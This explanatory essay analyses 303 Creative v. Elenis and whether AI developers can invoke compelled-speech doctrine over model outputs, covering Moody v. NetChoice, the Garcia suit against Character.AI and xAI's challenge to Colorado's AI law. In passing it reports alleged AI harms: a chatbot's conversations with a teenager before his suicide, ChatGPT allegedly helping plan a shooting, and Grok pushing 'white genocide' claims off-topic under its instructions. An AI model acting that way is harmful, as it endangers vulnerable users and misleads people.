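# 303 Creative v. Elenis and whether AI developers can be compelled to generate speech

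## What did the Supreme Court decide in 303 Creative v. Elenis?

In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis*, decided on 30 June 2023, the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to make a web designer, Lorie Smith, create websites celebrating same-sex weddings. The decision rested on the First Amendment's protection of free speech, which generally forbids compelled speech, meaning speech that the government forces a person or company to make or carry.

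Companies that build artificial intelligence models have since taken an interest in the decision. They argue that if a model's answers are speech, a government compels the company to speak when it dictates those answers or the values the model learns in training. The AI company xAI made this argument in a suit against Colorado, and the argument has also come up in the conflict between Anthropic, another AI company, and the US Department of War. How much the decision supports this argument depends on what the Court decided about Smith and what it left open.

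### A lawsuit before the first customer

Smith is a graphic artist who owns a small design business, 303 Creative. In 2016 she wanted to start making wedding websites. She believes that marriage is the union of one man and one woman, and she would not make a site celebrating any other kind. Colorado's public-accommodations law forbids businesses open to the public from refusing customers because of traits such as race or sexual orientation. The Congressional Research Service's *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023) explains that two of the law's provisions worried her. The Accommodation Clause bars a business from denying anyone "the full and equal enjoyment" of its goods and services on those grounds, and the Communication Clause bars it from announcing that it will. Smith wanted to post such an announcement. Midpage's case summary, *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), lists fines, cease-and-desist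 orders and mandatory training among the possible penalties.

Smith sued before Colorado had done anything to her. David Cole, then legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, which had backed Colorado, notes in *We Do No Such Thing* (2024) that she had not yet made a wedding website for anyone and nobody had asked her for one. Courts allow such pre-enforcement suits when a speaker faces a credible threat, because fear of a penalty can silence people before an official acts. Colorado had already pursued a baker who refused to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, and in the Supreme Court it did not dispute the threat to Smith. But it argued that the case had come too early, because without an actual website and couple, nobody could tell whether the state would be dictating Smith's words or only stopping her from turning a customer away.

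The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for Colorado, though it agreed with most of Smith's arguments. It accepted that the websites were "pure speech" rather than conduct that only happens to involve words. It also found that the law, as applied to her, was content-based, meaning that it would apply because of what her speech said. Content-based laws face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. (Laws aimed at conduct that burden speech only incidentally face a milder test, intermediate scrutiny.) Governments usually fail strict scrutiny, but the court held that Colorado passed. It reasoned that Smith had a kind of monopoly over her own designs, since nobody else could supply them, so only an order to serve everyone would give gay couples equal access.

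That reasoning was hard to defend. Dale Carpenter, a law professor who helped write a brief supporting Smith, objects in *The Volokh Briefs* (2025) that it makes the test meaningless, because any artist worth hiring is unique, so any order compelling her to work would count as perfectly tailored. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case only on the question of free speech.

### What both sides had agreed

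Because there was no customer and no refusal of service to examine, the courts worked from stipulations, which are facts both sides accept without proof. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the majority opinion, relied heavily on four of them.

- **The sites would be expressive.** They would contain "images, words, symbols, and other modes of expression". Gorsuch said that their status as pure speech followed directly from this.
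- **Each site would be custom work.** Smith would vet every project, talk to the couple, and tell their story in her own words with her own artwork. Gorsuch could therefore reject Colorado's comparison with an ordinary product that a shop sells to all comers.
- **The sites would carry Smith's message.** They would promote the couple's wedding and also her own idea of a true marriage. From this Gorsuch concluded that the speech was hers, even though it was partly the couple's too.
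- **Smith would work for gay clients.** She would "gladly create custom graphics and websites" for people of any sexual orientation, and would refuse content that offended her beliefs no matter who ordered it. For Gorsuch this made her objection one to a message and not to a customer. It also answered Colorado's complaint that the case had come too early.

In *On Stipulations and Expressiveness* (2023), Blake Reid argues that Colorado did not concede the case in its stipulations. He says the state agreed to banal facts about websites, namely that they contain words and pictures and that web designers design them. Its filings in the trial court disputed the legal conclusions, including the idea that viewers would attribute the message to Smith. Reid acknowledges the objection that Colorado turned down an evidentiary hearing when the judge offered one. He answers that a hearing settles facts,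 and the facts were not in dispute.

Reid seems right about what Colorado meant. His more useful point, for later cases, is that the majority either avoided saying where protected expression begins or defined it so broadly that it covers almost anyone who produces words for a client. The next company to invoke the ruling will probably face an opponent who stipulates to much less than Colorado did, so it will have to argue that its product is expression and that the expression is its own, two points Smith barely had to argue.

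### The majority's argument

Gorsuch relied on three precedents. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) the Court held that public schools could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag and recite the Pledge of Allegiance. In *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) it applied that principle to a public-accommodations law, holding that Massachusetts could not require the private organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay group marching behind its own banner, because the banner would change the parade's message. In *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000) it held that New Jersey could not make the Scouts accept an openly gay man as a leader, given the organization's stated opposition to homosexuality.

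Gorsuch relied on *Barnette* for the rule that officials may not make people profess what they do not believe. He cited *Hurley* and *Dale* as cases in which a state went too far by applying a public-accommodations law, valid in nearly all its uses, to expression. He thought Colorado was about to do the same. It did not matter that Smith would charge for her work or that she did business through a company. If the state could compel her, he wrote, it could also make a Muslim director shoot a film with a Zionist message, or an atheist muralist celebrate evangelical zeal.

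The precedent that helped Colorado most was *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights* (2006), known as *FAIR*. A group of law schools objected to the military's policy on gay service members and did not want its recruiters on campus, but Congress had made equal access for recruiters a condition of federal funding. Complying meant sending emails and posting notices for the recruiters, which is speech, but the Court upheld the condition. It said that the statute regulated the schools' conduct and that the speech was incidental to that conduct. Colorado argued that its own law likewise required businesses to serve everyone equally, and that any resulting speech was incidental.

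Gorsuch answered that the burden on Smith's speech was not incidental. Telling students where to meet a recruiter expresses very little, whereas Colorado would make Smith "utter what is not in [her] mind" on a question of political and religious significance. Carpenter argues, more sharply than the opinion does, that when a business sells speech, requiring it to serve everyone means requiring it to speak. He adds that the laws in *Hurley* and *Dale* would only have required people to make room for someone else's expression, while Smith would have had to compose her own.

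Gorsuch's opinion does not name the level of scrutiny it applies. He acknowledged that states have a compelling interest in fighting discrimination, but he never asked whether Colorado's law was the least restrictive way to serve that interest before concluding that the First Amendment did not allow the state to compel the speech. The Congressional Research Service observes that the opinion could be read as an unqualified rule that an anti-discrimination law can never compel speech, however strong the state's interest or careful the drafting. It could also be read as applying strict scrutiny without spelling out the steps. Lower courts will have to choose between the two readings, and a government defending a law against a compelled-speech claim has much better prospects under the second.

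### The dissent

In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that Colorado's law regulates whom a business serves and leaves it free to decide what to sell. In her view, Smith could fill every wedding site with biblical passages defining marriage as the union of a man and a woman, as long as she sold that site to any couple who wanted it. Sotomayor conceded that the law "would require the company to create and sell speech". She considered this burden on speech incidental because it came from a rule that bars all businesses from refusing customers.

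Justice Sotomayor's dissent applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). O'Brien had burned his draft card at an antiwar protest, but the Court upheld the law against destroying the cards because the government needed them to run the draft, a reason unrelated to his message. Under this approach, the level of scrutiny depends on the government's reason for regulating. Sotomayor thought Colorado's law was subject to intermediate scrutiny and easily passed. She also asked whether the majority's rule would let a department store offer "passport photos for white people" or a designer turn away an interracial couple. Gorsuch replied, "[W]e do no such thing."

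Cole thinks the majority and the dissent were answering different questions. A designer who would not print "Gay Pride" on a shirt for anyone may refuse to print it for a gay customer, but a designer who sells a shirt to straight customers may not refuse to sell the same shirt to gay ones. Cole thinks all nine justices would accept both statements and that they disagreed about which designer Smith resembled. He sides with the dissent on that point, with good reason, because Smith had asked for a court order that would let her decline to make any website for a same-sex wedding, including one whose content was materially identical to a site she would make for a man and a woman.

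Cole therefore reads the holding narrowly, as protecting a business only if it would refuse the message to anyone and the state is trying to suppress ideas it dislikes. The second condition limits the holding less than it seems to. Gorsuch said that Colorado had that aim, but he cited only the Tenth Circuit, which had treated ending discrimination and ending discriminatory ideas as the same thing. Another court could find the same motive behind many other laws on as little evidence.

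Other scholars doubt that either opinion draws the line correctly. Barak-Corren (2024), in *Cleaning the Mess of 303 Creative v. Elenis*, finds both the majority and the dissent muddled. Schwartz (2025) argues that turning people away because of who they are always expresses something, and that the Court has long dealt with this by classing discrimination as conduct. In Schwartz's view, this approach was unsatisfying in theory but worked well enough in practice until the majority's broad language about a government's "preferred message" put it in doubt.

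### Why no religious belief is needed

Smith's reasons were religious, and she had also sued under the Free Exercise Clause, the part of the First Amendment that protects religious practice. Five years earlier, the Court had used that clause to rule for the Colorado baker because state officials had shown hostility to his faith, but Smith's case had no such evidence. Her claim would also have raised the question of whether to keep the rule from *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a case about a different Smith. Under that rule, a neutral law that applies to everyone does not ordinarily have to make exceptions for believers. Some justices would like to abandon it but are unsure what should replace it. By deciding on speech alone, the Court could avoid reconsidering the rule.

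Because the Court decided the case on free-speech rather than free-exercise grounds, a business can rely on the ruling without showing a sincere religious belief. In *How to Read 303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), posted on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy within days of the decision, Carpenter says that the reason for the objection is irrelevant, "religious or not, internally consistent or not, odious or not". A company with shareholders and no religious beliefs can therefore raise the same claim as Smith, provided the government is compelling it to speak.

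### Five criticisms

In *From Gods to Google*, law professors Aviel, Kaminski, Massaro and Woods (2025) trace the problem to that openness. They argue that the Court developed strong protections out of sympathy for religious dissenters and thereby gave the same protections to technology companies. They criticize five moves in the opinion.

The Court decided the case on free-speech grounds instead of religious ones, which widened the class of possible claimants and changed what a successful claim does. In a free-exercise case, judges usually treat the law as legitimate and ask whether the believer should get an exemption. Gorsuch treated Colorado's law as an attempt to suppress ideas, which invites companies to challenge the regulation itself. In the later social-media case *Moody v. NetChoice*, religious groups asked the Court to reserve the protection for religious speakers, but Aviel and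 colleagues think that would violate the Court's rule against favoring some speakers over others.

Gorsuch's opinion called the designer's websites "pure speech". But a designer's refusal to serve a couple is partly speech and partly an act, and Aviel and colleagues say he should have asked which part Colorado was regulating. A protester with a sign, a man with a bullhorn in a residential street at night, and a bomber who has announced his reasons can all convey the same political message, but the First Amendment treats them very differently because of what each does while communicating. Separating speech from acts is more pressing for software, which consists of words and symbols and also does things. If words and symbols are enough for pure speech, very little digital regulation is safe from First Amendment challenge.

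**Whose speech it was.** The couple would commission the site, pay for it and send it to their guests. Smith could leave her name off, much as the law schools in *FAIR* could say they disagreed with the army. This is probably the weakest of the five on precedent. Aviel and colleagues themselves note that billboard companies and broadcasters have some First Amendment rights in messages that nobody attributes to them.

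The majority did not assess how heavily the law would burden Smith. At oral argument, Colorado's lawyer agreed that a designer could state on every site that its maker believes a valid marriage is between one man and one woman. Justice Samuel Alito remarked that such a designer would then not be serving any same-sex couples. Aviel and colleagues take this as proof that the burden was light. It also suggests that the law, as Colorado read it, would have done little for same-sex couples.

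**The Court did not weigh the state's reasons.** Gorsuch relied on *Barnette*, *Hurley* and *Dale* instead of applying strict scrutiny, though *Barnette* predates the Court's formal levels of scrutiny. In its other recent rulings for religious speakers, the Court had at least examined the government's aims. If the omission becomes a rule, a state could lose a case over a technology law without the court considering its evidence that the law prevents serious harm. This is the most serious of the criticisms for anyone who writes such laws. It is also the one whose predicted outcome is least certain, since Aviel and colleagues accept that the opinion does not rule out strict scrutiny in every compelled-speech case.

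### Carpenter's narrower reading

In his post, Carpenter argues that the opinion would not protect most businesses. On his reading, the government may not compel a vendor to create a product if the product is customized and expressive, it amounts to the vendor's own expression, and the vendor objects to its message regardless of who the customer is. All of these conditions must be met.

Most goods fail either the customization or the expression half of the test. A Ford pickup comes in millions of combinations of options, but choosing among them communicates nothing. A novel in a bookshop is expressive, but its author finished it before the customer came in, so selling it compels nobody to write. Passport photographs and pictures with a shopping-mall Santa are too routine to count, while a wedding photographer who works closely with each couple qualifies. Carpenter judges what is expressive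 by looking to media that law and tradition have long treated that way, and to elements such as writing and images, and excludes the work of even gifted tailors and caterers.

He also applies the test to websites. When a designer offers templates and couples add their own names and photographs, the speech is the customer's because the buyer customizes the product. Smith was different because she would write the text and draw the graphics for each couple.

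Carpenter's reading fits the majority's emphasis on original, customized work and Gorsuch's assurance that a "vast array of businesses" would notice no change. But it is one scholar's account of a ruling he had argued for, and he admits that the Court did not say how to separate protected speech from unprotected conduct. A judge who quotes only the passage about images, words and symbols could apply the ruling much more broadly than Carpenter does.

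### How a developer shapes a model's answers

An AI developer, the company that builds and trains a model, is further removed from the finished text than Smith would have been. It first selects and filters a large body of training data, from which the model learns its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer then fine-tunes the model, a further round of training that often uses sample answers and ratings of better and worse ones, to steer its tone, its refusals and the values its answers reflect. Once the model is in use, the developer can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with each user's prompt, and can run filters that block certain requests or replies. The developer makes nearly all of these decisions before the user types anything, and they apply to millions of conversations at once. The model then generates its answer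 piece by piece, usually with some randomness, and normally nobody at the company reads it before the user does. Smith planned to vet each commission, interview the couple and write the words herself. A model's answer may fit its user as closely as her sites would have fitted a couple, but no employee chose its wording. In that respect the developer is more like the seller of templates. But a model can write the couple's love story, which a template does not do, and its developer can train it to take a particular position on marriage or to decline the subject altogether.

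## Are a model's outputs the developer's speech?

To use *303 Creative*, a developer has to show that a law would change the developer's own message. Lawyers disagree about whether a chatbot's answer contains such a message. Some find the developer's expression in the many choices that shaped the model. Others would protect the answer whoever produced it, because people have a right to read it. Still others say the answer isn't protected speech because no person composed it. The right to read is a strong argument against banning answers, but a much weaker one for letting a developer refuse to produce them. A developer with a compelled-speech claim therefore mostly has to rely on the choices it made in shaping the model.

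### Editing other people's posts

The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided a year after *303 Creative*. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting how large social-media platforms could moderate posts, and NetChoice, a trade association, sued on the platforms' behalf. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might apply to. But to guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas probably could not apply its law to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage.

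Kagan concluded from fifty years of cases that ordering a party to carry other people's views raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if", that party is expressing something itself and the order would alter its expression. A newspaper could therefore refuse to print a politician's reply to its criticism, and the parade organizers in *Hurley* could turn a group away. But a shopping mall could not exclude people handing out leaflets, because its owner did not claim to be expressing anything. The platforms resembled the newspaper because they had written detailed standards about which posts they disfavored, and the resulting feed was their own expressive product even though other people wrote the posts.

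Some of this reasoning helps AI developers. Kagan said that a platform keeps its protection even if it excludes only a few kinds of post and carries nearly everything else, and whether or not users would attribute any single post to the platform. A developer that lets its model discuss almost anything, and whose users know that no employee wrote the answer, could make the same argument. But in a footnote Kagan set aside feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no independent content standards. A model that writes whatever its user asks for looks more like those feeds than like the ones the Court discussed.

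Kagan, who had joined the dissent in *303 Creative*, did not mention that case when she discussed the precedents, although the platforms had relied on it. The omission may mean little, since the cases about compiling other people's speech were closer to the facts. Still, it leaves AI developers with two precedents that the Court has not connected. Their models compose new text, as Lorie Smith would have done, but the developers mostly set general standards, as Facebook does.

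Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about automation. She thought that if people at a platform decide to remove posts promoting a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment would protect that decision even if the algorithm did most of the deleting by itself. She was less sure about a platform that asks an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content and leaves a large language model to work out what is hateful. She asked whether any human being has then chosen to exclude a particular view, but did not answer.

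A chatbot's developer delegates even more, because the model also composes the words. But Barrett's first example may be as relevant as her second. A developer that trains its model never to endorse a candidate has made a choice much like the one she would protect, even if the model generates the wording of each refusal.

### The ruling in *Garcia*

A trial court soon had to apply Barrett's question to a chatbot. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her statement to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), has the court's May 2025 order attached.

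The company argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims because users have a listener's right, meaning a right to receive speech. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could assert this right for its users. She compared the company to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But a listener's right requires speech, and she thought the company's argument fell short on that point.

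Character Technologies had relied on analogies, mainly to video game characters and social media conversations. Conway wrote that it had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". The company had to show that chatbots resembled protected media in the respects that earned those media protection, such as communicating ideas through plot and dialogue, as video games do. Citing Barrett's concurrence, Conway said she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

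It matters that Conway was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. She had no evidence about how the developer had trained or instructed its model, and she did not hold that chatbot output can never be speech. She let Garcia's product-liability claims proceed only so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, and not the ideas its characters expressed.

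The American Enterprise Institute's essay *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the judge's answer unfortunate, and FIRE, a free-speech organization, told the court that its answer departed from the way judges treat new media. TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued in a brief supporting Garcia that a model produces text by statistical methods, without human intent or expressive purpose. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers suing Character.AI, made the same point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, saying that developers set some rough parameters and then the chatbot is "on its own".

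The parties settled in January 2026. The court dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the suit for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The filings contain no admission of liability, according to Fortune (2026). This leaves a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, which other courts may find persuasive but need not follow.

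The question has come up again in a federal suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. She argues that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment as a defense, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Finding the developer in the output

After Conway's order, two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, asked her to allow an immediate appeal. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) gives the fullest account of where a developer's own expression might enter an output.

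CDT and EFF begin with ELIZA, an early chatbot. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wrote rules for how it would respond to certain words, so that a user who mentioned "my mother" would get a question about the rest of the family. Weizenbaum could not know everything ELIZA would say, because it often quoted its users, but he had decided how it would talk. CDT and EFF argue that today's developers do the same thing through more steps and with more people. They find editorial judgment at every stage, from the choice of training data to the canned replies that decline questions about political figures. Developers also commonly write a model specification, a document setting out what the model should and should not say. A company could also express a viewpoint through the rating of sample answers, for example by telling raters to favor answers critical of abortion and mark down those explaining how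 to get one.

These choices vary widely in how much they express. CDT and EFF count even unconscious bias in labeled training images as an expressive choice, which stretches the word "choice" too far to be its ordinary meaning. They also cite the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, which brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else. They say it did this because programmers had told it to emphasize that message. Such an instruction is far more expressive than unconscious bias, and it is hard to distinguish from an editor's order to run a story.

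Law professors had made similar arguments before *Garcia*. Peter Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) lists several of them and disagrees with them. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggest that in many common cases an output is its creator's speech. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo say that the distance between a bot's words and its human creator should not reduce the protection those words receive. Cass Sunstein, by contrast, attributes the output to the user.

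CDT and EFF also accept that not every output is the developer's speech. They say that when someone asks a chatbot for a poem about trees or a polite email to a noisy neighbor, the result is "primarily the expression of the user" and the chatbot is a tool. This concession is sensible, but it means the developer can't claim a large share of ordinary chatbot output as its own speech. It can still claim outputs on subjects where it has adopted some policy, and its case for those is fairly strong.

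### Protection without a speaker

Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, would start with the reader's rights rather than the developer's. In *AI + 1A* (2026), he argues that a reader's right to information does not depend on where the information came from. His best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law let the Post Office hold back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Court struck down the requirement because it burdened his rights as a reader. The ruling did not depend on whether the publisher in Beijing had any First Amendment rights.

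*First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978) supports the same conclusion. The Court struck down a Massachusetts law against corporate spending on referendums, reasoning that speech can inform the public whether it comes from a corporation or an individual.

Barthold anticipates the reply that readers have a right only to the speech that remains after the government has regulated its source. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court refused to let Los Angeles hold a bookseller responsible for every book in his shop, because he would protect himself by stocking fewer books and the public would have less to read. A developer facing penalties for its model's answers would likewise limit what the model outputs. Barthold also argues that calling a chatbot a product doesn't settle the question, since a book is a product too.

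Barthold thinks Barrett and Conway were wrong to look for a human choice behind each output. Jackson Pollock did not know where all his paint would land, a photographer leaves most of the work to the camera, and an editor might flip a coin to choose an article. If judges had to decide how much human choice was enough, Barthold says, they would have to reconsider whether all these works and choices are protected. He thinks some human choice anywhere in the process is enough, and that the court should then ask only whether the finished product is expressive.

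The examples are good, but they don't remove the difficulty. Pollock intended to make a painting, and nobody else's instructions determined its subject, whereas a company that builds a general-purpose chatbot intends it to write about whatever its users choose. Under *Lamont*, readers can have rights when the speaker has none, but people had written the *Peking Review* and meant something by it. The Court has not had to decide whether the same right covers text that no person meant to convey.

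### Nobody's speech

Salib argues that when a chatbot produces text, no one with First Amendment rights is communicating. The model has no such rights, and its developer did not write the rules it uses to compose answers. The model learned its weights in training, and people cannot yet read those weights well enough to predict what it will say. Most of its answers concern subjects the developer knows nothing about, and many express opinions the developer would reject. Salib compares the developer to a parent, who shapes how a child speaks without becoming the author of what the child says.

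Salib does not think the user is the author either. People ask a chatbot for an answer or a joke because they want something they haven't already thought of. He argues that a corporation cannot count as the speaker instead, because it has speech rights only to protect the people who speak through it.

But developers have more control over a model than a parent has over a child. Roughly speaking, they choose all of its training text, grade thousands of its responses and then give it standing instructions on subjects such as elections. They often do this to make particular answers more predictable. Salib's argument is convincing for the open-ended bulk of a chatbot's output, but less so for a refusal or standard reply that the company planned in advance.

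Salib's conclusion is also milder than his title. Even if outputs are not protected speech, he says, people have an interest in listening to them and in using them as tools for their own speech, as they use loudspeakers. Under the First Amendment, courts review restrictions on these interests with intermediate scrutiny or something weaker. Salib wants this result because he thinks that effective safety laws will have to restrict dangerous outputs, such as those that would help someone make a biological weapon, and that strict scrutiny could lead courts to strike down the laws most likely to work.

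Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* that speech requires an intention to communicate, which a model lacks because it only predicts likely sequences of words. They go further than Salib by concluding that users therefore have little or no right to receive a model's outputs. This position is harder to defend, because a government ban on chatbots discussing a war would keep information from readers whatever the model's intentions.

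Atkinson and colleagues allow that an output may be the developer's speech if the developer directs the model to produce a particular or distinct output, though a trivial filter would not be enough. This exception brings them close to CDT and EFF, since both sides would credit the developer with an answer it specifically planned. They disagree mainly about how early in the process a developer's choice can come and still make the output the developer's own.

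### From a right to read to a right to refuse

In *Garcia*, the company wanted to keep users' access to its chatbots, and a listener's right fits that aim. A compelled-speech claim differs because the government may be trying to give users more text rather than less. This difference appears in the various forms of output mandate, a legal duty to make a model's outputs include, leave out or change something.

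If a state requires a model's answers to omit all criticism of the governor, or to replace an accurate account of an election with a false one, users lose information they would otherwise have received. The listener's right supports a challenge to either requirement, and under Conway's ruling on who may assert that right, the developer could raise it on the users' behalf. If the state instead requires one added sentence giving the governor's side, users still receive the original answer. They may find the addition annoying or misleading, but the government has not kept any information from them.

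The right to hear can even favor the government. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Court upheld rules that required broadcasters to cover public issues in a balanced way, citing the audience's right, which it called "paramount". CDT and EFF quote that line in support of chatbot users. Barthold, who sees this danger, calls the decision a stain on First Amendment law and leaves it off his list of precedents. The Court relied on the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, which does not apply to chatbots, so *Red Lion* would not justify a fairness rule for AI. The decision still shows that a right to hear is compatible with compelling someone else to speak.

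Barthold warns that if outputs are not speech, the government could dictate what models "must say". His argument from readers' rights does not fully address that threat. His other argument, that developers act as editors, would address it, but it depends on the condition in *Moody* that the developer must be expressing something the mandate would alter.

### A poem praising a politician

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot for a poem praising her senator, and state law requires any such poem to also mention the senator's critics.

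In CDT and EFF's view, the poem is mostly the user's message. The law distorts what she wanted to say, so she is the most natural person to object. The developer might try to object on her behalf, as Character Technologies did when it invoked its users' right to receive speech, but that claim would be about her speech, not the developer's. The developer probably has no opinion of the senator. Smith would also have been writing for a customer, and the Court still treated the websites as her speech, but Colorado had agreed that they would express her own message about marriage. No one is likely to agree that the poem expresses the developer's own message.

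The developer has a stronger argument if it has trained the model not to praise any politician and the state orders it to start, because the law then overrides the company's own decision about content. This scenario most resembles Smith's case, though a court would still have to accept that a general policy applied by a model counts as the company's expression.

Barthold would protect the developer in both versions. He reads *Hurley* to mean that the parade organizers would have had the same rights if they had let everyone march. He may be right, but organizers who admit everyone still intend to hold a parade. A developer with no policy about political poems could look more like the owner of the shopping mall, who lost because he was not expressing anything.

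In Salib's view, asking a model for the poem is like asking another person to write one. Neither the user nor the company has spoken yet, and the law burdens only the user's interest in hearing and using the poem. If she reads it aloud at a rally, it presumably becomes her own speech. Atkinson and colleagues would attribute the poem to the developer only in an unusual case, for example if a system prompt had told the model to praise this particular senator.

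### Authorship and liability

Suppose the poem also includes a false claim that the senator's opponent took bribes. If outputs are the developer's speech, the developer may have defamed the opponent. It would also have a harder time invoking Section 230, the federal statute that shields online services from liability for material that others provide.

This may help explain why Character Technologies framed its defense around its users' rights. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that if the company doesn't claim to be the publisher, its own role under the First Amendment is unclear. A company that relies only on its users' right to read bears less responsibility as an author, but it also gives up the best argument that a government is compelling the company itself to speak.

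Being the author of a model's outputs would not make a developer liable for all of them. The First Amendment also protects authors. A politician who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was, which is difficult when no one at the company read the statement before the user did. Private individuals who sue usually have less to prove. For other kinds of harm, treating outputs as protected speech could help the developer, which is why Character Technologies sought that ruling.

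A developer may have more difficulty keeping its arguments consistent across lawsuits. In the Florida State case, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer can argue this and still maintain that it chose its model's general values. But if it tells one court that a model's answers express its considered judgment, a plaintiff in another court will ask why that judgment produced the answer that hurt her.

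## Does the ruling protect developers from laws about what their models say?

The clearest test is a suit against Colorado, the state that lost to Lorie Smith. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the Elon Musk company that develops the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block a state law meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI says the law would make Grok express Colorado's opinions about race and fairness. No judge has ruled on that argument, and it has a serious weakness, because the law was concerned with who gets the job or the loan. xAI has a more straightforward claim against the law's reporting duties, since the company itself would have to write the reports. But courts often give governments more leeway to require factual statements from businesses.

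### What Colorado required

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 "with reservations" in May 2024. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) quotes its main provisions, which applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about a Colorado resident. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

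Developers of such systems had to use "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of traits such as race, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a system could discriminate without anyone intending it. But the definition excluded using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

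Developers also had to describe the risks, and what they had done about them, to the businesses using their systems. They had to publish a summary on their websites. If they learned that a system had probably discriminated, they had 90 days to notify the attorney general. Each violation could cost $20,000.

### xAI's argument

The company begins with the choices that go into a model, using a simplified basketball example. After a first round of training, a model might give the link between "Jokić" and "basketball" a weight of 0.6, and the link for "Gilgeous-Alexander" 0.3. The model would then name Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets when asked for the best player. A developer in Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets could fine-tune it on data that favors Shai Gilgeous-Alexander, which would raise his weight to 0.9 and change the answer. Developers can shift real models' answers in roughly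 this way, although those models don't store an opinion in a single number.

xAI says that it made similar choices for Grok. It quotes a system prompt telling the model not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated. To comply with Colorado's law, it says, it would have to undo some of this work by retraining the model, adding filters or rebalancing the data. One technique it describes is to add "she worked as an engineer" to training data that contains "he worked as an engineer".

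xAI cites *303 Creative* in paragraph 9, where it argues that Colorado would force Grok's output on certain subjects "to conform to a controversial, highly politicized viewpoint". It then quotes Gorsuch's opinion, with its own name in brackets, to argue that the state "may not compel [xAI] to speak its own preferred messages."

If that is right, Colorado's law has to pass strict scrutiny, and xAI argues that it cannot. xAI says the law covers unintended disparities, and perhaps even clerical work such as making a spreadsheet of applicants for a judge's clerkship, while other state and federal laws already forbid intentional discrimination. xAI also argues that users have a right to receive Grok's answers unaltered, and it brings separate claims under other parts of the Constitution.

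### Hiring decisions and messages

Colorado has not had to answer the complaint, because the court suspended the deadline. Its most obvious defense is that the law regulated conduct. In *FAIR*, the law-school case, the Court remarked that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without becoming a law about speech. SB 24-205 looks similar. It could apply to a system that produced only a credit score. Even the broad language xAI objects to covered content "concerning a consumer" that somebody then used as a basis for a decision. Grok's answer to a user who asked whether affirmative action is fair would not normally fit that description, so the law did not dictate what Grok said on the issue where xAI says Colorado was imposing its opinion.

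Working in words does not by itself protect xAI from laws about what Grok says. Employment agencies also work largely by telling employers whom to consider, and federal law has long forbidden them to refer people on the basis of race.

xAI can reply that Grok is one model, so retraining it to treat job applicants differently could change its answers about politics too. This is plausible, but the company overstates it. It says that every way of complying would mean altering the training data, the model's internal structure or the fine-tuning, and then lists changes to the system prompt among the available techniques. A developer can write a separate system prompt for a hiring product. The duty of care also covered only a system's "intended and contracted uses", and xAI's consumer terms already prohibit using the chatbot for employment or lending decisions. Its terms for business customers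 contain no such express ban, so the law would have affected mainly the products it sells to them.

### A résumé summary as xAI's speech

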